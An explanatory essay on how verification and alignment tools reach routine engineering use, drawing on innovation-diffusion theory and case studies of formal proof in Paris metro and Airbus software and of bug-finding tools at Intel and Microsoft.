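# How alignment and verification tools move from research into routine engineering

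## What counts as routine use, and how new tools get there

Alignment and verification tools are programs and methods that help engineers check whether a computer system does what they want, or make it more likely to. Some check ordinary software and date back to the 1960s, while others are a few years old and deal with AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Nearly all began as research at a university or company, and many never got beyond that stage. A smaller number have become part of the daily work of engineers who have never read the original papers.

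Technical merit is a poor explanation for why some tools came into routine use and others didn't. Engineers at one company may run a program analyser on every code change, while an equally powerful analyser from the same years is found only in conference proceedings. The same puzzle appears in three families of tools.

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for writing a specification, a precise statement of what software or hardware must do, and proving that the system meets it. Such a proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test, but it is worth little if the specification is wrong.

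Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model. As a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An interpretability library provides ready-made code for recording and altering them. Researchers can also use the library to train a probe, a small classifier that detects, from the activations alone, whether the input has a property such as containing a harmful request.

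Evaluation frameworks, or eval harnesses, test an AI model from the outside. They run a set of tests, score the model's answers and keep the logs. Of the three families, they most resemble the automated test suites programmers already had.

### Protected spaces

The theory that deals most directly with technologies not yet good enough to compete comes from research on cleaner transport and energy. In *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* (1998), Kemp, Schot and Hoogma observed that people had ideas for sustainable technologies, but products that matched what users wanted in performance and price were mostly not on the market. They proposed strategic niche management, the "creation, development and controlled phase-out of protected spaces" in which people use and experiment with a promising technology. The experiments are meant to show whether the technology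 is desirable and to speed up its development and spread. A niche here is a setting in which people use a new technology that could not yet compete in the general market.

*Strategic Niche Management as a Tool for Transition* (Schot, Kemp and colleagues, 1999) examined twelve European experiments with alternative transport and described a familiar problem. Companies developed prototypes with public research money, then shelved them because bringing them to market looked too expensive. A protected space gets around this by temporarily exempting some money and effort from the usual calculations of managers, users and regulators. Real users can then try the technology, which provides some lessons that come only from use.

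How people in the niche form expectations, build networks and learn affects what happens next. Schot and Geels reviewed ten years of research on these three processes in *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys*. Expectations help most when they are widely shared, specific enough to guide the work, and supported by results from ongoing projects. A network should be broad enough to include outsiders and deep enough that the people who attend its meetings can commit their organisations' resources. First-order learning means gathering facts about whether a design works, while second-order learning means changing the assumptions behind it, such as what users want it for.

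Many of the demonstration projects in that review did badly on these counts. Small circles of insiders ran them and treated users as consumers with fixed needs who would accept or reject a finished product. Without outsiders, participants seldom questioned their own assumptions. The projects also lacked money and a foothold in existing institutions because they didn't involve people from the established industry. A software research group could easily make the same mistake by improving its library for years without ever working with the person who decides what runs before a company's product ships.

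Too much shelter may be a problem. Schot and Geels discuss an objection by Anique Hommels and two co-authors, who argued that innovations do better when their makers expose them to risk and opposition from the outset. Schot and Geels reply that controlled exposure was always part of the idea, and that radical technologies with no ready market would not get started without protection. They concede that researchers should pay more attention to how protection ends. Their larger concession is that niches, though crucial to big technological shifts, cannot bring them about alone, because much depends on what happens outside the niches.

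### Shielding, nurturing, empowering

For years this literature said little about what "protection" consisted of, until Adrian Smith, Rob Raven and their co-workers divided it into parts. In *The politics of low carbon innovation*, Smith, Kern and colleagues studied solar power, offshore wind and carbon capture in Britain and the Netherlands, and distinguished three functions of protection. Shielding keeps ordinary selection pressure off a technology that would otherwise be rejected early, because its established rivals have had years of small improvements and have an infrastructure built around them. Nurturing helps the technology improve. Empowering makes it able to compete, or changes the rules under which it competes.

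Earlier work had missed the function of empowering, which gives a technology two ways out of its niche. Advocates can make the technology fit and conform, so that it succeeds by existing standards, or they can stretch and transform those standards to suit it. In software, a prover that reports errors inside the editor a programmer already uses is taking the first way out. A law that requires companies to test their models before release opens the second. Smith and colleagues found that both take a great deal of political work. Even the first takes more than waiting until the product is good enough, because somebody has to persuade buyers that it is.

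Norway, for example, shielded electric cars with a tax exemption. Buyers paid neither value added tax nor purchase tax, which together added an average of 50% to the cost of a car, according to The Nordic Page's *Is Electric Car Dream Fading in Norway?* (2017). In August 2026, fully electric models made up a record 98.7% of new passenger cars, according to official figures cited in Ackx's *Norway's new cars are 98.7% electric. Its new vans are 44.9%* (2026). The state is now removing the protection in stages. Most new electric cars will carry 37,500 kroner more in VAT in 2027, Hole reports in *Frykter flere elbil-fordeler ryker* (2026). Some communities have also withdrawn their toll discounts. The Labour government allows this despite protests from the Greens, according to Norway's News in English's *Electric car owners may lose another benefit* (2026).

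This is the controlled phase-out described in the 1998 definition, and it is unfinished. The record month came before the 2027 tax rise, so it cannot show how the cars will sell without tax protection. The vans in Ackx's title are another reason for caution. Less than half of the new vans in the same country that month were electric, so a technology can succeed in one market while still struggling in a related one.

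The hard part of protecting a new technology is deciding when to stop. *Learning to shield* (Boon and Bakker, 2016), a study of rules that protect new medicines and electric vehicles, describes this as a balancing act. The whole development can collapse if governments remove protection too early, but removing it too late produces "lazy" actors who live off the support. The paper also distinguishes the width of protection (which technologies get it) from its depth (how much each gets), and both apply to research funding. Giving forty interpretability projects a year of salary each favours width. Paying six engineers to maintain a single library for a decade favours depth and duration, and will look wasteful if the library turns out to be the wrong one.

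### What potential users see

Niche theory is mostly about a technology's surroundings. The American sociologist Everett Rogers focused more on how a technology looks to people who might adopt it. He opened with cases in which good ideas failed to spread. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave the sailors on one of his four ships lemon juice every day. They stayed healthy, while scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships by halfway through the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795.

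Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, named five attributes that help to explain why some innovations spread faster than others:

- Relative advantage: how much better the innovation seems than whatever it replaces.
- Compatibility: how well it agrees with people's values, past experience and needs.
- Complexity: how hard it seems to understand and use. This is the only one of the five that slows adoption.
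- Trialability: how far people can try it on a small scale first.
- Observability: how easily others can see the results.

All five are matters of perception, so an objective advantage that nobody perceives does not speed adoption. Rogers considered relative advantage and compatibility the most important. His example of incompatibility is a Peruvian village of two hundred families where local custom reserved boiled water for the sick. A health worker campaigned there for two years to get people to boil their drinking water and persuaded eleven households. His example of trialability is an early survey in Iowa, in which every farmer had planted hybrid corn on part of their land before planting it on the rest.

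Safety tools are what Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, called preventive innovations, which ask people to act now to avoid something unwanted later. They spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) puts low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance in the same class. An engineer may spend a day writing a specification, but nobody sees the crash it prevents or rewards the engineer for preventing it. A safety tool is therefore likely to do better when it also provides an immediate benefit, such as a bug report the same day.

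### How long it takes

In 1985, the computer scientists Samuel Redwine and William Riddle studied how many years a software technology takes to go from idea to common practice. They collected case histories of more than a dozen technologies, including compilers, structured programming, the Unix operating system and formal verification, and placed each on a scale of six phases. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, describes what happens in each phase and what marks its end.

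| Phase | What people do | What marks the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Investigate ideas and concepts | A key idea, or a clear statement of the problem |
| 2. Concept formulation | Discuss the ideas informally and publish partial solutions | A clear solution in a paper or a demonstration |
| 3. Development and extension | Try the technology out and widen it into a general approach | A version that people can use |
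| 4. Internal enhancement and exploration | Apply it to real problems, stabilise it, write training material | Use outside the group that developed it |
| 5. External enhancement and exploration | Do the same in a broader group | Substantial evidence of value |
| 6. Popularization | Sell and support production-quality versions | Milestones at 40% and 70% of the community |

*Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) describes a study which found that software technologies generally took 15 to 20 years to go from a formulated concept to the point where popularization could begin. The fastest took 11 years and the slowest 23, with a mean of 17. After a technology had been developed, it still took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available. Compilers had reached popularization, the sixth and last phase, by 1975, and Unix had by 1982. Formal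 verification was still in the fifth phase when the study came out.

The sample behind these figures is small and comes from the 1960s and 1970s, and Locklear notes that Redwine and Riddle themselves thought it difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timetable from those of others. The 40% and 70% marks also depend on who is counted. Pfleeger argues that the right denominator is the group a technology suits, but admits that this group is not always easy to identify. With a handful of customers, a prover for railway signalling might pass 70% of the few companies that build signalling systems, though it will never reach 40% of all programmers.

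Redwine and Riddle also thought it nearly pointless to push a technology toward wide use without certain conditions, including a clearly recognised need, reports of good experience elsewhere, committed managers, and training with plenty of examples. Most of these conditions concern the organisation adopting the technology, so a researcher cannot meet them by improving the algorithm.

### Where the theories part company

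The three accounts lead to different predictions about the same tool. By Rogers's attributes, a prover that works well but takes a month to learn should fail to spread, because it is complex and hard to try in small portions, and its benefits are invisible. Under niche theory it could still spread, because advocates can change the rules until companies have to use it, whether or not their engineers like it. Only niche theory implies that a well-funded tool with no way out of its niche will fail when its grant ends. This makes it the most useful of the three accounts for safety research, where much of the money comes from people who are not customers, though critics question whether it explains outcomes or only redescribes them afterwards.

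Rogers would expect a free evaluation framework to spread without protection if it installs with one command and looks like the test suites engineers already write. But Redwine and Riddle's figures imply a long delay whatever the tool is like. If somebody formulated the concept in 2017, popularization should begin no earlier than 2028, and around 2034 in an average case. This prediction is the easiest to refute, because one AI tool in general use five years after the first paper would show that the old range no longer holds.

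Two of the accounts contradict each other on whether a technology spreads faster when users can easily modify it. Rogers found that users often modify an innovation as they adopt it, which he called re-invention, and that the freedom to do so speeds its spread and makes it last. Redwine and Riddle listed "easily modified technology" among the things that slow adoption, because people will stop to alter it. They also wanted technology that different user groups could tune to their own practices, which is in tension with that claim. The disagreement matters in practice for most interpretability libraries and evaluation frameworks, because they are open-source code that anyone can copy and change.

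Mandates fit uneasily into this pattern because they can come before there is much evidence for a tool. A mandate is a requirement to use a tool, or to produce the result it gives, and it can come from a law, a regulator, a certifier, a customer, a platform owner or a company's own binding policy. In one of Pfleeger's examples, the US Department of Defense required its suppliers to use the programming language Ada because Ada's benefits seemed too obvious to need careful study. In another, the British Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods for safety-critical systems when there was little evidence of how much they helped. Both mandates created users who could then supply the evidence. These examples seem at odds with Pfleeger's own "rule model", which matches adoption by mandate with laggards, the cautious last sixth of any audience, who adopt a tool only when ordered to. That model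 implies that mandates come after the evidence is in.

### Four tests of routine use

None of the three theories says precisely when a tool has arrived. Redwine and Riddle come closest with their percentages, but a percentage of users leaves out what those users do with the tool. Routine use here has a working definition of its own. It means use that passes four tests:

1. Engineers who did not build the tool run it.
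2. It runs by default in development or production.
3. Its result can change a decision.
4. Someone pays for its upkeep.

A tool that passes all four tests has moved into routine use, one that passes only some has partly done so, and one that passes none outside research has stalled.

"By default" means that the normal procedure includes the tool, and leaving it out takes a deliberate act. The use need not be daily, so a proof that engineers carry out once for each new train line qualifies if they cannot open the line without it. A tool passes the third test if its results *can* change a decision. A smoke alarm that has never gone off passes if people would leave the building when they heard it.

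Gatepost, an invented library, has partly crossed from research into routine use. A university group wrote it to probe the activations of a customer-service model and raise a flag when someone seems to be trying to get another customer's data. It passes the first test because a bank's engineers install it without the group's help. It fails the second because they run it by hand before a release, and only when somebody remembers. It fails the third because the flags go into a log file and nobody at the bank has the authority to hold back a release because of them. It fails the fourth because its only maintainer is a doctoral student who finishes in June and has no successor.

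Suppose the bank then adds Gatepost to the automatic checks before every release, blocks any release in which the probe misses more than a set share of planted attacks, and pays a contractor to keep the library working with new models. Gatepost is now in routine use. The probe is no more accurate than before; only the bank's procedures and budget have changed. Gatepost can also lose that status. If the bank cancels the contract and the library doesn't work with the next model, the engineers will probably switch off the check so they can ship, and Gatepost will no longer meet three of the four tests.

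### Why downloads and citations are weak evidence

Public figures about software usually don't show whether a tool meets these tests. A download count is the number of times computers fetched a file, often without any person choosing to. Automated build systems download the same package many times a day, and installing a popular program also downloads dozens of smaller libraries that its users have never heard of. Even a download that someone chose is evidence only for the first test, and weak evidence, because that person may never have run the code.

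Buying a tool is a stronger commitment than downloading one, but purchases have also been misleading evidence of routine use. Pfleeger describes organisations that bought CASE tools, programs meant to automate parts of software design, which later vanished from the market. Others trained their staff in methods that the staff then did not use, or used wrongly, because the methods did not solve the problem or did not suit the organisation. Each of those purchases and courses would have counted as an adoption in a survey.

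Rogers recalls a mistake he made as a doctoral student in 1954, when he asked an Iowa farmer about a new weed spray. The farmer described at length the unusual ways he used it, but Rogers recorded him only as an adopter. Counting adopters in the Peruvian village could mislead in a similar way. One woman boiled her water every morning because she was ill and custom prescribed it. She did not know that boiling killed germs, and by her own reasoning she would have had no cause to continue once she recovered. The engineering equivalent is a team that runs the evaluation because a customer's checklist mentions it, and files the result unread.

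Citations are an even weaker sign of use. Locklear examined how papers citing Redwine and Riddle used the study and found that most only mention it, while a few apply its six phases to a technology. Research tools are likewise cited under related work by authors who have never installed them. Citation counts also vary by database, since Locklear found 57 citations of the study in the Association for Computing Machinery's database and 242 on Google Scholar.

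Download and citation counts can also understate routine use. A prover with eleven industrial customers may have almost no public downloads, because the vendor delivers it under licence, and few recent citations, because its theory was settled decades ago. If those eleven companies cannot certify a product without it, it passes all four tests. The evidence that would settle the question is harder to get than download counts. It could be a company's release procedure, a certificate that names the tool, a maintenance contract, or an engineer's account of a result that stopped a launch.

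## Formal proof in railway and aircraft software

Before software can drive a metro train in service, an independent assessor must examine the evidence that it is safe. A certification authority does the same for software that controls an airliner in flight. Most of the evidence comes from testing, but since the late 1990s some metro builders and aircraft makers have also submitted mathematical proofs, which their engineers now produce as part of ordinary development.

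### The B method on a toy door interlock

The B method, which dates from the late 1980s, is a way of writing a program and its proof together. Suppose the program controls the doors of a train. The engineer starts with an abstract model containing two variables: `moving`, which is true or false, and `door`, which is open or closed. Next comes the invariant, a condition that must hold at all times:

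> if `door` = open, then `moving` = false

The train may stop and the doors may close whenever they like. The other two operations carry conditions:

- *depart*: if `door` = closed, set `moving` to true; otherwise do nothing.
- *open*: if `moving` = false, set `door` to open; otherwise do nothing.

The tool generates proof obligations from this model, which are statements that must be proved before the model counts as consistent. The starting state must satisfy the invariant, and each operation must preserve it, meaning that if the invariant holds before the operation, it must hold afterwards. For *open*, the prover substitutes "open" for `door` in the invariant, which leaves `moving` = false to be shown. The operation's condition supplies that, so the proof takes one line. If the engineer had forgotten this condition, the prover would have had to derive `moving` = false from the invariant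 alone. The proof would have failed, because a moving train with closed doors also satisfies the invariant, and the failed obligation would have led the engineer to the missing condition.

A real train has a speed sensor that delivers a number v, for example in tenths of a kilometre per hour, rather than a variable called `moving`. The engineer therefore writes a more concrete model and links it to the abstract one with the condition that `moving` is false exactly when v = 0. This step, called refinement, adds proof obligations, because the concrete program may only do what the abstract model allows. Suppose a programmer deals with a noisy sensor by letting the doors open whenever v is below 5. At v = 3 the concrete program opens the doors, but the abstract model keeps them shut because the train is moving. The obligation is false, so it cannot be proved. The programmer can go back to v =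 0 or ask for the abstract model to treat anything under half a kilometre per hour as standing still, but a person has to judge whether that change is safe.

Engineers keep refining the model until it contains only things a computer can execute. They write this last version in B0, a reduced language without sets or quantifiers (Leuschel, 2024, *Programming in B*). A translator then turns it into code in a language such as Ada or C.

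The proof assumes that the hardware works. If the speed sensor sticks at zero, the program will open the doors of a moving train while still satisfying the proof. Engineers have used B for real doors between metro platforms and tracks, and the guarantee in *Safe and Reliable Metro Platform Screen Doors* (2023) likewise holds as long as no component fails.

### Paris Metro Line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998 as the first fully automated metro in Paris. Its operator, RATP, chose the B method after seeing the trouble with Line D in Lyon. Work on Line D began in 1979, but its automatic pilot had budget and schedule problems and was not complete until 1992, according to Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021), a presentation on the website of a tool for writing B. The software that supported the method was still a prototype when RATP became interested. RATP, the French railways and the transport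 research institute INRETS spent €3 million over five years strengthening it. In niche theory's terms, they were shielding and nurturing the software. RATP was also going to run the trains that depended on it, whereas many of the demonstration projects that Schot and Geels reviewed had no partner that planned to use the technology.

The engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. They still did functional validation, integration validation and on-site tests, but no longer relied on testing to find coding errors in the finished software. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that neither these stages nor two decades of operation revealed a bug after the proof was complete.

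That account comes from the company that makes the tool, and it covers only detected bugs. Claude Hennebert of RATP, the customer, said in April 1998 that "the software was almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), published by the toolmaker, reprints his remark. "Almost" doesn't quite match a count of zero, though he may have meant other parts of the software. Even so, the record is remarkable for a system that carries passengers without a driver.

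The same 2020 article describes a later, larger program with over 300,000 lines of generated Ada, which produced 23,000 proof obligations. The tool proved 83% of them automatically, leaving engineers about 3,900 to prove interactively. To help the tool, they added 3,000 mathematical rules, about 450 of which also needed proofs by hand. In *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (International Railway Safety Council, 2017), RATP notes as drawbacks that formal methods require rare skills and cover only the application software or the hardware.

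Siemens, whose engineers had built the Line 14 system, then used B on New York's Canarsie line, according to *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Essamé and Dollé, 2006). It also used B to automate Line 1 in Paris, where CLEARSY reread the models and the Ada code as a second check, and more recently Line 4. Alstom generates code with B for a rival product, which runs on more than 100 metro lines worldwide, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025). *Safety Demonstration for a Rail Signaling Application in Nominal and Degraded Modes*, by Mota, Dmitrieva and colleagues, describes how RATP used a different set of proof tools, made by Prover Technology, for a signalling system from Thales.

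### What the railway standard asks for

The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, never required these companies to use proof. EN 50716 recently replaced it, and countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. Both standards sort safety-related software into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 for the greatest risk, and grade techniques for each level.

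In the current text, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), formal proof of software components is "recommended" at levels 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at levels 3 and 4. The stronger phrase sounds close to an order, but a company can use another technique if it writes down why. Often it doesn't even need a special reason. For analysing and testing components at the top two levels, the standard approves two combinations:

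- formal proof, dynamic testing and a measure of test coverage; or
- static analysis, dynamic testing and a measure of test coverage.

Static analysis here can mean a design review or a study of how control passes through the program. An assessor must accept either combination and may check only that the company applied it correctly. Both combinations include dynamic testing, which is mandatory at these levels, so a company can use proof in place of static analysis but not in place of testing. The rules on modelling are looser still, because the company has to pick one of ten highly recommended options, which include formal methods and everyday techniques such as sequence diagrams.

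Railway standards also recommended formal methods after engineers had already used them. *Software is infrastructure* attributes their place in the standards to the success of projects such as those that used the B method.

### Astrée and abstract interpretation

With B, engineers prove a program as they write it. Astrée, which researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building in November 2001, analyses existing C code. It looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a table or producing a number too large to store. Nobody has to write a specification for it, because the rules of C already define these errors.

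Its method is called abstract interpretation: the analyser replaces exact values with approximations that are simple enough to calculate with. The simplest approximation is an interval. Suppose a program reads a whole number x between 0 and 100 from a sensor, computes y = 2x + 5, and divides by y. Testing every case would take 101 runs. The analyser does a single calculation on ranges:

- x lies in [0, 100]
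- 2x lies in [0, 200]
- y lies in [5, 205]

Zero is outside the last range, so the division is safe for every reading. If the program also uses y to look up an entry in a table numbered 0 to 199, the analyser raises an alarm because y can reach 205. The alarm is justified, since readings of 98, 99 and 100 give values of y past the end of the table. A tester who tried 0, 50 and 90 would have missed the problem. Loops are harder because a range may grow on every pass. The analyser repeats the calculation until the range stops changing, and can switch to a wider range so that the analysis finishes.

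An interval contains every value a variable can take, and often some it cannot. Astrée is therefore sound, meaning it reports every possible run-time error, but it sometimes raises false alarms. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives the example of a program that sets B to true when X is zero, and later divides by X only if B is false. An analyser that tracks only the range of X would flag the division as a possible error. Astrée also tracks how B depends on X, so it raises no alarm.

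False alarms decide whether such a tool is usable. In a program with 100,000 operations, a false alarm on 1% of them leaves engineers with 1,000 cases to examine by hand. Mauborgne reports in *ASTRÉE* that Airbus evaluated the tools then available and concluded that it had no formal specifications to give them, could not hire highly educated experts to run them, and could not investigate too many false alarms. The researchers responded by designing Astrée for only one family of control programs, and users could then tune it to a particular program. Delmas and Souyris of Airbus observed that this required close cooperation between the toolmakers and the tool's users.

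In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. It analysed the 132,000 lines of C in 1 hour and 20 minutes on a PC, with no false alarms. Patrick and Radhia Cousot had published the underlying theory 26 years earlier, in 1977. That is longer than any technology in Redwine and Riddle's sample took to approach popularization.

Accounts differ on when Airbus began to depend on Astrée. École Normale Supérieure dates the tool's operational use to the end of 2004, shortly before the A380's maiden flight. In 2009, *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, still listed this kind of proof among the techniques Airbus was validating for future projects. Perhaps engineers had run Astrée on the A380 code without yet giving the results a formal role. By 2015, according to Miné and Delmas's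 *Towards an industrial use of sound static analysis*, industry had deployed Astrée for sequential C programs, but not for programs in which several tasks run at once. ANR's *INS* reports that a publicly funded successor for those programs took four years to get through 1.6 million lines of Airbus code and still raised many alarms.

### How a proof earns certification credit

DO-178C is the standard for software in civil aircraft. It sets objectives for each stage of development. Software is assigned a level based on how much harm its failure could do, from A for flight controls to E for in-flight entertainment, and the level determines the number and rigour of the objectives. A company receives certification credit when the authority accepts an activity as meeting an objective, so the company doesn't have to meet it another way.

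Many of the costliest objectives concern whether the finished code meets its requirements. The previous version, DO-178B, expected companies to show this by testing, and then to measure which parts of the code the tests had exercised. A supplement that RTCA, the standards body, published in December 2011 offers an alternative. DO-333 applies only to companies that choose formal methods, and it lets a proof stand in for some of the tests. Coverage measurements make no sense for a proof, which doesn't run the code, so the supplement substitutes four other checks. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, set them out:

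- Cover: every requirement has its proof, and engineers have justified each assumption behind it, such as the range of a sensor.
- Complete: the requirements give an output for every input condition.
- Dataflow: outputs depend only on the inputs that the design intends.
- Extraneous: no code is present without a requirement. People must check this by review, because the supplement does not accept formal analysis for it.

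Airbus had used a similar method, called unit proof, for years. One engineer writes down what a C function must do, as conditions that hold before and after it runs. Another writes the function, and a proof tool then tries to show that the code satisfies the conditions. Unit proof has replaced some of the unit tests, which check functions one at a time, for parts of the critical software on the A380, A400M and A350. Airbus still tests the assembled software. Tools that look for run-time errors, such as Astrée, automate source code reviews that engineers used to do by eye. Airbus did not regard these tools as an alternative to testing.

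A proof about source code loses its value if the compiler mistranslates the code. Airbus had to analyse the compiler's output to address this. In early 2026, CompCert, a compiler whose translation is mathematically proved correct, was qualified for a new computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft. According to CompCert's developers, this was the first time anyone could claim credit for critical avionics software based on the choice of compiler. CompCert's vendor, AbsInt, explains in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* that this credit allows proofs about the source code to replace certain tests of the machine code.

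### Did the rules cause the adoption?

Standards can affect the use of formal proof in three ways. They can require a result, as DO-178C does in calling for evidence that code meets its requirements. They can recommend a method, as EN 50716 does, or accept a method as evidence, as DO-333 does. None of these standards requires formal proof. For Line 14, the customer decided to use the B method.

The demand for evidence under DO-178C has not led every company to write proofs. In *Formalise to automate* (2018), Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues reported from Airbus that most avionics software still depended on informal specifications, peer reviews and handwritten tests. Proof had appeared "here and there" on the company's own projects. Testing also had a good safety record. As of 2013, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements since DO-178B came out in 1992.

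The order of events also counts against the claim. Airbus engineers had used unit proof industrially since 2002, nine years before DO-333. Because it departed from DO-178B, they had to persuade the authorities to accept it as an alternative method. They also kept the change small. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris write in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* that proof was "quietly introduced" on the A380 in place of unit testing, without changing the overall development process. Smith and colleagues call this fitting and conforming. The rules changed later. HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) names the Airbus experience among the likely reasons for the 2005 decision to set up a subgroup on formal methods. Specialists from Airbus and Dassault Aviation helped to write the new version of the standard.

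Regulation mattered mainly through its effect on cost. Moy and Ledinot note that aircraft projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on everything else in development. At Airbus, verification had reached about 70% of total development spending. A company that must pay for this testing saves money when a proof replaces part of it, but for a company with no such requirement, proof would be a new expense.

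Dassault experimented with formal analysis on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. Checking by hand that abnormal inputs could not break the software took about a person-month for every release. Setting up the formal analysis also took a person-month, so it saved no time on the first release. After that the analysis was largely automatic and saved roughly a person-month on each new release. The benefit therefore depends on how often a company revises a program, which may explain why firms with short projects stay with tests.

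Other estimates of the savings are less solid. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of detailed design and unit verification by 75% with a new, largely automated process. By 2018 it had missed that target and expected to save 50%, but it had no definite measurements yet. For railways, the European project 4SECURail calculated that formal methods would return about five times their cost, but this is a projection.

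### Verdict

| Test of routine use | B in driverless metros | Unit proof at Airbus | Astrée at Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who did not build it run it | Yes, at Siemens and Alstom | Yes, since 2002 | Yes |
| It runs by default | Yes, it generates the product's code | Yes, in the new process: every function needs a proof or a test | Yes, the new process starts it automatically |
| Its result can change a decision | Yes, a failed proof sends the engineer back to the model or the code | Yes, a function without a proof needs a correction or a test | Yes, engineers have to resolve its alarms |
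| Someone pays for upkeep | Yes, CLEARSY develops and distributes the tool | Yes, Airbus funds the process | Yes, AbsInt has sold it since 2009 |

Formal proof is now in routine use in driverless metros and at Airbus. The Airbus entries are based mostly on the 2018 account. At that time, Airbus was using the new process on two medium-sized projects and intended to use it on all new ones. One of the next projects planned was the ATR computer for which CompCert gained its qualification in 2026. Proof had only partly become routine at Dassault, where its use was still experimental in 2013.

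## Bug-finding and design-checking tools at Intel, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon

Intel, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon sell most of their products without asking an authority to certify the code. A proof earns no certification credit for those products, so a verification tool has to justify its cost in another way, such as by preventing an expensive recall like Intel's in 1994.

### Intel and the Pentium bug

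In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that his Pentium computer got some divisions slightly wrong. The chip looked up intermediate results in a built-in table, and five entries were missing. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374, when the answer is 1.33382. Intel argued that a typical spreadsheet user would run into the flaw once in 27,000 years, but customers complained, and in December the company offered to replace every affected chip. It took a $475 million charge.

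Intel could not correct a table inside chips it had already sold, whereas a software company can usually send out a correction. Intel also could not have found every such error by testing. There are about 18 billion billion pairs of 32-bit numbers, so a machine that tried a billion divisions a second would need 585 years to try them all.

Formal verification spread through Intel's chip design in the years that followed. In 2009 a team led by Roope Kaivola reported on the Core i7 processor's execution cluster, the part that carries out the chip's basic instructions. The team had used formal verification as its main check on the cluster and had dropped coverage-driven testing of it. The work took about twenty person-years. The Pentium bug probably helped get such work funded, though processors were also becoming too complex to test well, which would have pushed Intel in the same direction.

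### How SLAM checks a driver

Part of Microsoft's problem was in device drivers that other companies wrote. A driver connects Windows to a piece of hardware, such as a network card, and a bug in it can crash the whole machine. Drivers must follow rules when they call Windows functions. For example, a driver must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock, which stops two parts of a system from changing the same data at once. A driver may break this rule only on a rare path through its code that tests never reach.

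SLAM checks C programs against rules like this. The project began at Microsoft Research in early 2000, according to Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*. Suppose a driver does three things:

- if x > 0, it acquires the lock;
- it copies some data, leaving x alone;
- if x > 0, it releases the lock.

A programmer can see that this is correct. SLAM gets there in four steps:

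1. **Abstract.** SLAM builds a simpler program with the same branches and calls, but with only true-or-false variables. At first there is just one, for whether the driver holds the lock. Since x is gone, each "if" can go either way.
2. **Check.** SLAM explores every path through the simpler program. One path skips the first branch and takes the second, so it releases a lock that the driver never acquired.
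3. **Test the suspect path.** SLAM returns to the real driver and works out which value of x would lead down that path. It would have to be both greater than zero and not greater than zero, so the alarm is false.
4. **Refine.** SLAM adds a second variable, for whether x > 0, and starts again. Now the two branches always go the same way, no path breaks the rule, and SLAM has proved that the driver obeys it.

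If the programmer had mistyped the last condition as x ≥ 0, SLAM would have found in step 3 that x = 0 works. It would then have reported a bug and the path that leads to it.

The simpler program can do everything the real one can, plus some things the real one can't, so a proof about the simpler program also holds for the real one. Astrée's intervals work on the same principle, but Astrée's users tuned the analyser by hand, whereas SLAM finds the missing detail automatically. The cycle of checking and refining may never end, because a program can have an unlimited number of states, but in practice it nearly always ended. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011) reports that 97% of answers were definite for drivers written to an older Windows model, and 100% for those written to a newer one.

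### Static Driver Verifier and Windows certification

SLAM still needed rules to check, and a driver isn't a complete program, because Windows calls it from outside. From 2002, a team in the Windows organisation built Static Driver Verifier (SDV) by adding ready-made rules, a simplified model of the operating system, and scripts that needed only the driver's build instructions from the user. Driver developers did not have to write a specification. Microsoft wrote each rule once, and the effort was worthwhile because it could check that rule on thousands of drivers that used the same interface.

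Writing API rules took considerable effort at first. A senior manager remarked, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." The team then wrote guidelines and taught other people. By the 2009 version, experts in formal verification had written only 60 of more than 210 rules, and software engineers and interns had written or reworked the rest. Designers of the newer driver interface changed it where they found a rule hard to express.

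While developing Windows 7, Microsoft made SDV a quality gate for its own drivers. Engineers ran it after all their other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Microsoft fixed every one. Between 90% and 98% of the reported defects were real, depending on the type of driver. SLAM reached this point nine years after the project began, while the fastest technology in Redwine and Riddle's sample took eleven. However, Redwine and Riddle were timing adoption by a whole profession rather than by a single company.

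Microsoft later required some outside companies to use the tool too, as a condition of Windows certification. Under its *Windows Server Must-Fix Code Analysis and Static Driver Verifier Errors*, manufacturers that wanted a network or storage adapter certified for Windows Server 2016 had to rid the driver of listed errors that SDV or a simpler analyser, Code Analysis, could detect. Microsoft chose errors that the tools identified with few false alarms and that could crash or hang a machine or corrupt its data. It also drew on crash reports from real computers. Microsoft imposed the rule as the platform's owner, without a legal requirement, and as at Airbus, the tool had already been in use for years.

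The mandate remained after Microsoft retired SDV. In the *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, the team responsible for the driver development kit told developers that it would leave SDV out of the kit for the 24H2 version of Windows so that it could concentrate on CodeQL, which turns code into a database that engineers can search for faulty patterns. Several developers replied that they would hardly miss SDV. One had found it "very problematic" to run, and another blamed years of neglect.

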